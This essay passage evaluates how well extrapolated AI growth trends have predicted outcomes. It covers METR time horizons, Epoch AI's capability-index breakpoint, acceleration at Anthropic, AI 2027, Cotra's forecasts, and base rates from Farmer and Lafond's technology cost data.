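The intervals are not directly comparable, because those for the original tasks reflect only the scatter of the models around the line. But the estimates help to separate the two possible causes. On the original tasks, horizons grew a third faster since June 2024 than over the whole period, and new tasks cannot explain that increase. For models released since 2023, switching to the new tasks shortened the estimated doubling time from 172 to 131 days. The models were largely the same, so most of that difference probably comes from the tasks. Comparing METR's original doubling time of 7 months with the 131 days therefore overstates how much progress sped up.

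A change in the calculation can have the same effect. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the note in which Alexander Barry examined Opus 4.6, also describes a mistake in METR's curve fitting. An unnecessary penalty on steep curves had made every curve too shallow, which raised the horizons of strong models and tended to lower those of weak ones. Correcting the mistake in March 2026 cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent and those of earlier models by less.

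A cut of 20 per cent removes about a third of a doubling. That hardly changes a trend measured over six years, but if the doubling time is estimated from a single year, it could rise from 4.3 months to 4.9. Barry also tried other reasonable curves, and some lowered recent models' horizons by as much as 35 per cent. Choices like these mostly affect the newest models, because those are closest to the limit of the suite, and those models also determine whether the trend appears to bend.

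Another check is whether a bend in METR's 50 per cent horizons also appears in its 80 per cent horizons, as it should if AI were improving faster at everything. One reader commenting on *METR Time Horizons* observed that the 80 per cent horizons stagnated after GPT-4, rose quickly until OpenAI's o3, and then returned to roughly their earlier slope. Another noted that Opus 4.6, whose 50 per cent horizon had attracted attention, lay close to the straight line through o3 and GPT-5.2 at 80 per cent. The difference suggests that noise inflated some of the latest 50 per cent horizons, although Barry's work shows that the usual curve also lowers 80 per cent horizons.

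METR could not keep using its old tasks forever, because a suite whose longest task takes 30 hours would eventually have produced a false slowdown. In May 2026, it added a warning to its current results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The November 2026 update from Kinniment and colleagues used longer tasks and put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or 110 days. This is within January's interval of 107 to 161 days, so it is not evidence of a further speed-up. It also fits the early guess of 3 to 5 months from March 2025, which has held for METR's kind of task through more than a year and a half of new models and two changes of suite. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) still gives a range of four to seven months, which is sensible as one estimate for the whole period since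 2019.

### Epoch AI's breakpoint

The Epoch Capabilities Index offers a partly separate test because it combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI took 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept the 17 that set a new record. It then tried 5,000 possible dates for a bend. The best date was 8 April 2024, when the index's growth rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year.

| | Estimate | 90 per cent interval |
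|---|---|---|
| Points a year before the bend | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Points a year after the bend | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Ratio of the two | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the bend | 8 April 2024 | March 2023 to August 2024 |

The bent line had an AIC score of 43.6 and the straight line 48.8, a difference Epoch AI converted into 13.5 times as much support for the bend. The BIC scores were 47.0 and 50.4, respectively. Epoch AI also redrew the 17 points at random 2,000 times, allowing repeats. The bent line had the lower AIC in 90 per cent of these trials and the lower BIC in about 80 per cent.

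This evidence is weaker than it looks, because 17 points are few for a model with a bend. The small-sample correction to AIC adds 5.5 to the bent line's score and 1.8 to the straight line's, counting the scatter as a parameter in both, which lowers the ratio of support from 13.5 to about 2.2. The AIC scores also imply an F of about 10. That is more than twice the 4.6 needed for a date fixed in advance, but only a little above the 8.7 needed for a date found by searching. By itself, the search provides moderate evidence for a speed-up and little information about its size.

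Epoch AI had not compared the bend with a smooth curve, so it tested more alternatives in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). It fitted eight curves to each of four measures, using only data from earlier AI models, and scored their predictions for the next six months. It then added one more observation and repeated the test. This is fairer than comparing how well the curves match the data they were fitted to, because an unnecessary bend tends to make predictions worse.

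Progress sped up on three of the measures: the Capabilities Index, METR's horizons and an index of mathematics tests. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions overall. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. But several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not give a precise growth rate.

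The fourth measure, a programming benchmark called WeirdML, showed no speed-up. It gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and AI companies have not focused their training on such conditions. It also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a modest bend. The other measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and companies can train on the result. The evidence for faster progress is therefore much better for those fields than for AI in general.

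In September 2026 Epoch AI updated the two lines for its index. Record-setting reasoning models had gained 14 points a year since September 2024, and other models had gained 6 points a year until early 2025. These lines help explain why the earlier breakpoint came five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning models. When those models appeared, their line was 4.7 points above the other one, equal to about nine months of progress at the old pace. A segmented regression whose lines must meet cannot jump, so it has to start rising faster before the jump happens. Extended backward, the two lines cross in February 2024, when there were no reasoning models. The search had probably found a real change, but the change was partly a jump, and the date was wrong.

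### Has progress at Anthropic doubled in pace?

A second possible speed-up is more recent. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times as fast. METR staff had worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed employees and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

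The main published measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. The interval excludes 1, which would mean an unchanged pace, but the range across methods nearly reaches it, so the choice of method matters at least as much as the scatter of the scores.

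METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR suggested that this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. In Epoch AI's records, the best score rose 12.8 points a year from September 2024 to GPT-5 Pro in October 2025, then 18.2 points a year to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, which is also 1.4 times as fast. But GPT-5 Pro was about two points below the trend, and splitting the series six weeks later, at Google's Gemini 3 Pro, reduces the ratio to 1.2.

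The estimate for Anthropic also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that a single jump when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos, with no other change of pace, could explain the data from public models alone. Including recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made a one-off jump less plausible. This comparison is fair only if the older models are also dated from when Anthropic had them working internally. If they are dated from their public release, the unreleased models are counted at an earlier stage than the others, which would itself bend the line upwards.

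AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. That claim is broader than METR's finding, which concerns well-specified tasks. The cause of the speed-up is even less certain. METR guessed that AI's help with research accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably helped start it in late 2025.

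METR based its conclusions on more than the benchmark. Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information from the report, cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose where they depended on the missing evidence. METR also said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Outsiders can therefore treat the doubling as a well-informed evaluator's judgement, but the published numbers alone support only the less definite claim that Anthropic's progress has probably sped up by somewhere between a little and a factor of three.

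## How have extrapolated trends in AI turned out?

Forecasters have been extrapolating AI growth rates for years, and several of their forecasts are now old enough to score. To score one, we need to know what data it was based on, what it implied for a given date, what had happened by then, and whether anyone changed the measure in the meantime.

### Training compute

In 2018 OpenAI estimated that the computing power used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. It based the estimate on well-known systems, from AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition program, to AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from late 2017. Compute had grown about 300,000-fold, which is 18 doublings in a little over five years. OpenAI was describing past growth, though it gave reasons why the trend might continue for a while, and other people soon used the rate as a forecast.

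OpenAI's rate, a doubling every 3.4 months, was far too fast as a forecast. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) gives a doubling time of 5 to 6 months for frontier models between 2010 and 2024. In the seven years after 2017, OpenAI's rate would have multiplied compute by 27 million, while a doubling every 5 to 6 months would have multiplied it by between 16,000 and 110,000. Extrapolating OpenAI's rate to the end of 2024 would therefore have overestimated compute by a factor of several hundred.

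The later estimate also covers OpenAI's years, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI misjudged the rate or growth slowed afterwards. If compute did double 18 times between 2012 and 2017, it must have doubled only every 7 to 11 months in the rest of the period. But OpenAI may have overestimated the rate from the start, because its chart ended with AlphaGo Zero, which used an exceptional amount of compute. If AlphaGo Zero had needed a tenth as much, the doubling time from the first system to the last would have been 4.2 months. The two estimates also include different systems, which may explain part of the gap.

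### The 7-month trend

METR's forecast was wrong in the other direction. The table extends METR's March 2025 trend, in which time horizons double every 7 months, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon of 56 minutes. It also shows a doubling every 4 months, the middle of the faster range that METR had also suggested.

| Date | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | METR's measurement | Tasks |
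|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 1 h 36 min | 2 h 22 min | 2 h 17 min (GPT-5) | Original |
| November 2025 | 2 h 16 min | 4 h 25 min | 4 h 49 min (Claude Opus 4.5) | Original |
| February 2026 | 2 h 53 min | 6 h 42 min | about 12 h (Claude Opus 4.6) | Time Horizon 1.1 |
| November 2026 | 7 h 21 min | 34 h | up to 27 h | New suite |

The first two rows are the fairest test because METR had not yet changed the tasks. After nine months, the 7-month trend was too low by a factor of two. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, a level the 7-month trend would not have reached until the end of 2027. The faster path predicted horizons well throughout, although it was not METR's headline forecast.

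Some people expected faster progress in 2025 than occurred. That August, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) reviewed arguments for very fast progress that had seemed reasonably compelling. According to those arguments, bigger training runs and much more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, might have produced an 8-hour horizon by then, but GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. ryan_greenblatt estimated that horizons had doubled every 135 days so far that year, compared with 210 days historically, and concluded that progress was somewhat faster than before, but not much. The 8-hour forecast looked badly wrong in August, but Opus 4.6 probably passed 8 hours only six months later.

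A forecast of a slowdown has not come true so far, though it still could in 2027. The early-2026 post *METR Time Horizons* put recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It argued that companies had been rapidly raising the share of their compute used for reinforcement learning, and could not keep doing so once that share was large. Tenfold growth a year is a doubling every 3.6 months, the same pace METR reported in November.

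Once a trend is famous, people can keep using the old number or forget what it was. O'Neill and colleagues still used a doubling time of 7 months in 2026 to project AI capabilities to 2030. Over four and a half years, that means about 200-fold growth, while a doubling time of 3.6 months means more than 30,000-fold. Newsroom America, summarising a report on METR's November update, incorrectly stated that the original plot had shown a doubling every four months, which would make the 2025 forecast look almost perfect.

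Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) took more care in *The Customer Is the Builder*, where they used METR's data to study whether companies might start building their own software instead of buying it. They found a doubling time of about 129 days since 2023. METR's January estimate for the same start date was 131 days, so adding several more months of models barely changed the figure. Malo, Yu and Qiu call their projections an extrapolation and state in advance that a longer doubling time would count against their argument.

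### AI 2027

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published AI 2027 in April 2025, a detailed scenario in which AI automates coding and then AI research during 2027. The scenario relied partly on METR's horizons, but assumed faster-than-exponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before.

By August 2025 the AI 2027 scenario looked too fast. In *tdko's Shortform*, a thread of short posts, tdo (2025) gave GPT-5's horizon at an 80 per cent success rate as 25 minutes. Another reader pointed out that the scenario's graph showed 4 hours by the end of the year, nearly ten times as long. A third noted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, was about 75 per cent, while the scenario had forecast 85 per cent by the end of August.

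In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It compared the actual speed of progress with the speed in the scenario, so 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. The overall result was about 0.65. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast, at about 20 billion dollars a year instead of 18 billion. Its valuation reached 500 billion dollars in October 2025 instead of June. The clearest miss was SWE-bench Verified. AI 2027 had forecast that the best score would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5 per cent.

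Progress on the time horizon ran at 1.04 times the speed of a central path from the group's April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the speed of the path on the published graph, which contained an error. The reader who objected in August had apparently been using that graph. A forecast is hard to score when people can check it only against a faulty graph. It seems right to hold the group to the graph as well as the model, because the graph was what readers saw.

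The averaging method also affects the grade, by as much as the evidence does. Seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, so the group averaged within each category first and got between 0.58 and 0.66. Without grouping, the 15 predictions have a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. Grouping them is reasonable, because seven predictions about compute are not seven independent tests.

In August 2026 the group raised the grade to between 0.7 and 0.9, according to *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026). It had since dropped some old predictions from the calculation, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so part of the improvement may come from removing one of the worst misses. The group's biggest error was in predicting how much the public would care about AI, though it thought people did care much more than a year earlier and wondered whether it had picked the wrong survey. It also conceded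 that one of the scenario's main political events for mid-2026, a Chinese national effort to consolidate AI development, had not happened.

By November some readers thought that AI progress was ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Mowshowitz wrote that METR's finding at Anthropic, that progress was about twice as fast as before, was several months ahead of the scenario. In AI 2027, AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. The two figures measure slightly different things. METR compared Anthropic's pace with its earlier pace, whatever the cause of the change, while AI 2027 compared research with AI to research without it. The readers' conclusion might well be right, but it rests on METR's single, uncertain figure.

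Measured time horizons, which are closer to what the scenario extrapolated, are behind AI 2027's forecast. The central path from the April 2025 model reaches about three working weeks, or 120 hours, at 80 per cent success by the end of 2026. METR's November figure of 27 hours is less than a quarter of that, and is for 50 per cent success, an easier standard. If success falls with task length as gradually as it did for Opus 4.6, the 80 per cent horizon would be under 3 hours. METR's new tasks may be harder, but they would have to be far harder to account for the gap.

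Naam compares the scenario with work inside AI companies and judges it more harshly. At 80 per cent success, AI 2027's horizons are 111 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 114 times as long as Google's. Those ratios include both the scenario's errors about benchmarks and the gap between benchmarks and everyday work, so AI 2027 can be roughly on schedule for benchmarks while being far off for everyday work.

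The group itself now gives horizons less weight, because nobody knows how long a horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers. It prefers to extrapolate how much AI speeds up coding. It subtracts 1 from the speed-up, so that no help counts as zero, and assumes that the remainder grows exponentially. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, the reported speed-up rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months, so the remainder rose from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months.

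This doubling time comes from two surveys of people's impressions. If the first survey had found 1.5 instead of 1.25, the doubling time would be 2.7 months. The group lengthens its estimate to about 3.5 months to allow for the unusual strength of one Anthropic model, and one of the forecasters then settles on 5 months after considering colleagues' opinions. That forecaster expects the speed-up to rise from 2 now to 20, enough to replace the programmers, after 4.2 doublings. That would take until the spring of 2028 at 5 months per doubling, but only until the spring of 2027 at 2 months.

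### Cotra's 24 hours

On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra published forecasts for the year, including one for the longest 50 per cent time horizon on software tasks at the end of December. The best model at the time, Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied slightly under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Because the recent pace might have been faster, Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40.

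Three weeks later Anthropic released Opus 4.6, and METR then estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours, though the estimate was noisy. In March Cotra, who had since joined METR, said the January forecast was much too conservative and guessed that horizons would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. Cotra did not take the 12-hour estimate literally and also relied on other evidence. Opus 4.6 had solved most of the longest tasks at least once, and AI agents had written a web browser and a C compiler. Those projects would take people weeks or months, though they had unusually precise specifications. With ten months of fast progress still to come, Cotra no longer found it plausible that agents would fail half the time at 24-hour tasks.

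METR's figure in November was up to 27 hours. If that figure is taken at face value, the January forecast was very accurate and the March revision made it less so. At a doubling every 3.6 months, the figure would reach about 35 hours by the end of December, which is still inside the January range.

But the new figure comes from a different task suite. The old one had no task longer than 30 hours, so METR could not have used it to confirm a horizon of 100 hours. METR's update also added more open-ended tasks, while Cotra's guess was about the sorts of tasks in the old suite. Cotra had predicted that METR might struggle to build similar new tasks that were hard enough.

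If Opus 4.6 really had a horizon of 12 hours in February, and horizons then doubled every 3.6 months, they would reach 96 hours at the end of December, almost exactly Cotra's revised guess. If they instead started from 27 hours in November and grew at the same rate, they would reach 35 hours by the end of December. The two results differ by a factor of 2.7, although both assume the same growth rate.

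The 12-hour estimate may have been too high. Alexander Barry's checks for METR produced estimates between about 5 and 9 hours, and a value near the bottom of that range would explain the whole difference. Alternatively, the new tasks may be harder for AI than old tasks of the same length, so that 27 hours on the new suite corresponds to 70 on the old one. METR would need results for the same models on both suites to separate the two explanations. ErnestScribbler also found that plausible errors in the human times can shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3, which makes the level even more uncertain.

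The January forecast is doing better on the measure that METR now publishes, and the March forecast looks too high but has not clearly failed. Cotra was right that horizons would grow faster than they had from 2019 to 2025. If the March forecast was wrong, it was because it applied a faster pace to a starting point that was probably too high.

Cotra's other forecasts for 2026 give a different kind of evidence, because they did not depend on METR's tasks. They covered ten tasks, two in each of five fields. In each field, Cotra gave about an 80 per cent chance that AI could do one task by December, and about a 20 per cent chance that it could do a harder one. Cotra's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scored the forecasts in mid-August, with much of the work delegated to AI models.

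| Field | Easier task (80%) | Harder task (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Video games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: done | Match a practised top player at Slay the Spire 2: not yet |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party: unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests: far off |
| Video | A coherent 4-minute film: close | A 10-minute film of festival quality: not yet |
| Game design | A passable two-hour visual novel: probably done | A ten-hour game as good as a named classic: not yet |
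| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad: done | Write a paper fit for a top journal: ambiguous |

If the probabilities were right, about five of the ten milestones should be reached by the end of December. By August two clearly had been, a third probably had, and the mathematics paper depended on whether the proof or the writing counted. Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30 to 50 per cent faster than expected. This judgement is based on very few clear results, and Cotra noted that tasks which are easy to specify are also easier for AI. It fits the faster growth in time horizons, but the wedding example shows that horizons and milestones can differ widely.

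### Fifty-three technologies

Four or five stories are too few to show how large an error to expect from the next forecast, so it helps to look at a larger set of trends, including ones that nobody found exciting. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to beer and polystyrene, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen significantly. They then made hindcasts, using only the data up to some past year to forecast later costs and comparing the forecasts with what happened. They based each forecast on six yearly costs and forecast up to 20 years ahead, which gave 6,391 forecasts.

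Farmer and Lafond used a random walk with drift, in which each year's logarithm is last year's plus a steady step μ and a random shock. A shock therefore shifts all later values, whereas in a log-linear fit the next value after a bad year is expected to return to the line. Random-walk forecasts start from the latest value rather than from a line through all of them, and on average they were more accurate, especially for the next few years.

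The estimate of μ is the average yearly change, which depends only on the first and last values. If K is the typical size of a shock and the record contains m changes, the estimate has a variance of K²/m. A forecast τ years ahead multiplies that error by τ, so it contributes τ²K²/m to the variance. The τ shocks still to come contribute τK². Since the analyst also has to estimate K from the same record, the average squared error, in units of the estimated K², is

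(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

Five yearly counts give four year-to-year changes, so m = 4 and the first factor is 3. The table shows the square root of the formula, which is the typical error as a multiple of the estimated K.

| Years ahead | 5 yearly values | 16 yearly values | Endless record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 4.9 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 8.5 | 3.8 | 2.8 |

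Even with a perfect estimate of the trend, forecast errors grow with the square root of the distance, because future shocks accumulate. With a short record, uncertainty about μ soon dominates and the error grows almost in proportion to the distance. With only four values, m is 3 and the formula divides by zero. An analyst can still calculate an interval, but the average squared error is infinite, because four values will sometimes produce a very small estimate of K.

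The conference with attendances of 100, 160, 220, 340 and 450 shows what this means in practice. Its yearly changes in natural logarithms are 0.47, 0.32, 0.44 and 0.28, with an average of 0.376 and a standard deviation of 0.091. Four years ahead, the forecast is 450 × e^(4 × 0.376), or about 2,025 people. The multiplier for three degrees of freedom is 3.18, so the 95 per cent margin is

3.18 × 0.091 × √(4 + 4²/4) = 0.82

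and the interval runs from about 890 to 4,600 people. A log-linear fit gives a similar forecast of 2,120, but its interval, from 1,450 to 3,100, is much narrower. The data are the same. The difference comes from assuming that an unusually good year has no lasting effect, which seems doubtful for a conference whose visitors tell their colleagues about it.

Farmer and Lafond also found that shocks tended to continue from one year to the next. If half of each shock carried over, the margin in the example would grow by roughly another fifth.

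Technologies that improved faster were also less predictable. On average, K was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. DNA sequencing was among the fastest, with its cost falling at a rate of 0.84 a year, and it had a K of 0.83. By this rule, something that grows as fast as the conference should have a K of about 0.31, more than three times the value estimated from its own five counts. With that K, the interval would run from 370 to 11,000. Conferences are not technologies, but the comparison is a reason to distrust a short series that looks unusually smooth.

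METR's forecast of 7-month doubling looks better by the same standard. Doubling every 7 months is a rate of 1.19 a year, which implies a K of 0.92. For a forecast 21 months ahead from a six-year record, that gives a typical error of a factor of 4. METR's November measurement was 3.7 times the forecast, so the error was about as large as expected. The rule also suggests that Cotra's January range was somewhat narrow. Around the same median of 24 hours, a 60 per cent interval would have run from about 10 to 58 hours. Both calculations apply the rule to growth slightly faster than that of any technology used to derive it, and they treat horizons like costs.

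Knowing more about a technology does not necessarily improve forecasts much. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) tested Wright's law, which ties falling costs to the total number of units produced so far, against a simple trend over time. Wright's law did only slightly better. When one method gave a large error, the other usually did too, and in the same direction.

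These base rates probably make extrapolation look more reliable than it is. Farmer and Lafond left out 13 technologies that had not clearly improved, including nuclear power, whose costs had risen. Someone extrapolating an early fall in costs cannot know whether the technology will end up resembling the 53 they kept or the 13 they left out. But some of their series, such as television sets, mixed real changes in cost with changes in quality, and cleaner data might have given better forecasts.

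### Borrowing a growth rate

An analyst can borrow the growth rate itself from comparable series, as well as the scatter. The comparable series provide a prior, which is an estimate made before looking at the new data. The combined estimate lies between the prior and the new series' own rate. If s is the standard error of the series' own rate, and d is the standard deviation of the rates among comparable series, the series' own rate gets the weight

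w = d² / (d² + s²)

and the average of the comparable series gets the rest. A short, noisy series has a large s and therefore counts for little. As it grows longer, s shrinks and the prior matters less.

Suppose the price of a new electronic component has fallen at a rate of 0.30 a year over five yearly prices, which halves it every 2.3 years. Farmer and Lafond's rule gives a K of 0.25, so s is 0.25/√4, or about 0.12. Their data include four kinds of hardware:

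| Technology | Yearly rate of improvement |
|---|---|
| Hard disks | 0.58 |
| Transistors | 0.50 |
| DRAM memory chips | 0.45 |
| Laser diodes | 0.36 |

The average is 0.47 and d is 0.09. The component's own record gets a weight of 36 per cent, which gives a combined rate of 0.41, or a halving every 1.7 years. With sixteen yearly prices, the record's weight would be 67 per cent.

The hard part is deciding which series are comparable. The chemicals in the same dataset improved at rates between about 0.01 and 0.12. If the component were a chemical, the same five prices would give a combined rate of only about 0.08, and its price would halve every eight or nine years. That estimate depends almost entirely on the prior, although a measured rate of 0.30 would also be some evidence that the component did not belong with the chemicals. Analysts should therefore state which series they used and try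 another plausible group. For a protest movement, the group has to include campaigns that faded after two or three marches, which leave the fewest records.

In the same way, a prior limits how far a single surprising measurement moves a forecast. When METR published its estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, the recent trend implied about 7 hours for a model released that week. METR's 95 per cent interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, corresponds to a standard error of 0.64 on a logarithmic scale. If the trend could predict a new model's horizon to within a factor of 1.5, a standard error of 0.41 on the same scale, the new measurement would get a weight of 28 per cent and the combined estimate would be 8.3 hours. From there, horizons would reach 24 hours by the end of December if they doubled every 7 months, the old pace, and 47 hours at the recent pace. Cotra had other reasons for going higher, but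 an estimate that noisy should have moved the forecast only part of the way.

### Few cases, and famous ones

In all these cases the quantity kept growing, but the forecasts were wrong about how fast. The forecasts of 50 per cent horizons, which looked at most two years ahead, were off by a factor of four or less. AI 2027's path for 80 per cent horizons looks too high by a factor of roughly 40, unless METR's new tasks are much harder than the old ones, and the seven-year extrapolation of compute was too high by a factor of hundreds. Forecasters also changed their predictions readily in response to recent news. During 2025 the AI Futures Project came to expect advanced AI later, and in 2026 slightly sooner, while Cotra revised a year-long forecast within two months. In every case, somebody changed the systems, the tasks or the list of predictions before the outcome was known.

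But METR's trend, AI 2027's horizons and Cotra's forecast all depend on one data series from one organisation, so they provide less evidence than three separate cases would. When models improved quickly in late 2025, all three were affected. PauseAI's protests are a separate case, but they add little evidence because almost any turnout in November would have been consistent with their 7-month doubling.

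These examples are also here because they were famous, and a growth rate often becomes famous by being extreme. OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time drew attention because it was so short. When people pick out the fastest of many short trends, they are partly selecting for luck, so the later rate will tend to be slower even if the underlying rate hasn't changed. AI 2027 was a bold scenario, and a less dramatic one based on the same data might have found few people willing to grade it. Forecasts that AI would soon stall are probably missing because few of them gave a number and a date.

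Asking many people the same questions before the answers exist gives a better sample. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses one such survey, which the AI Digest ran for 2025. The participants expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88 per cent by the end of the year, but it reached only 81. They underestimated the leading AI companies' sales, which were about twice what they had expected.
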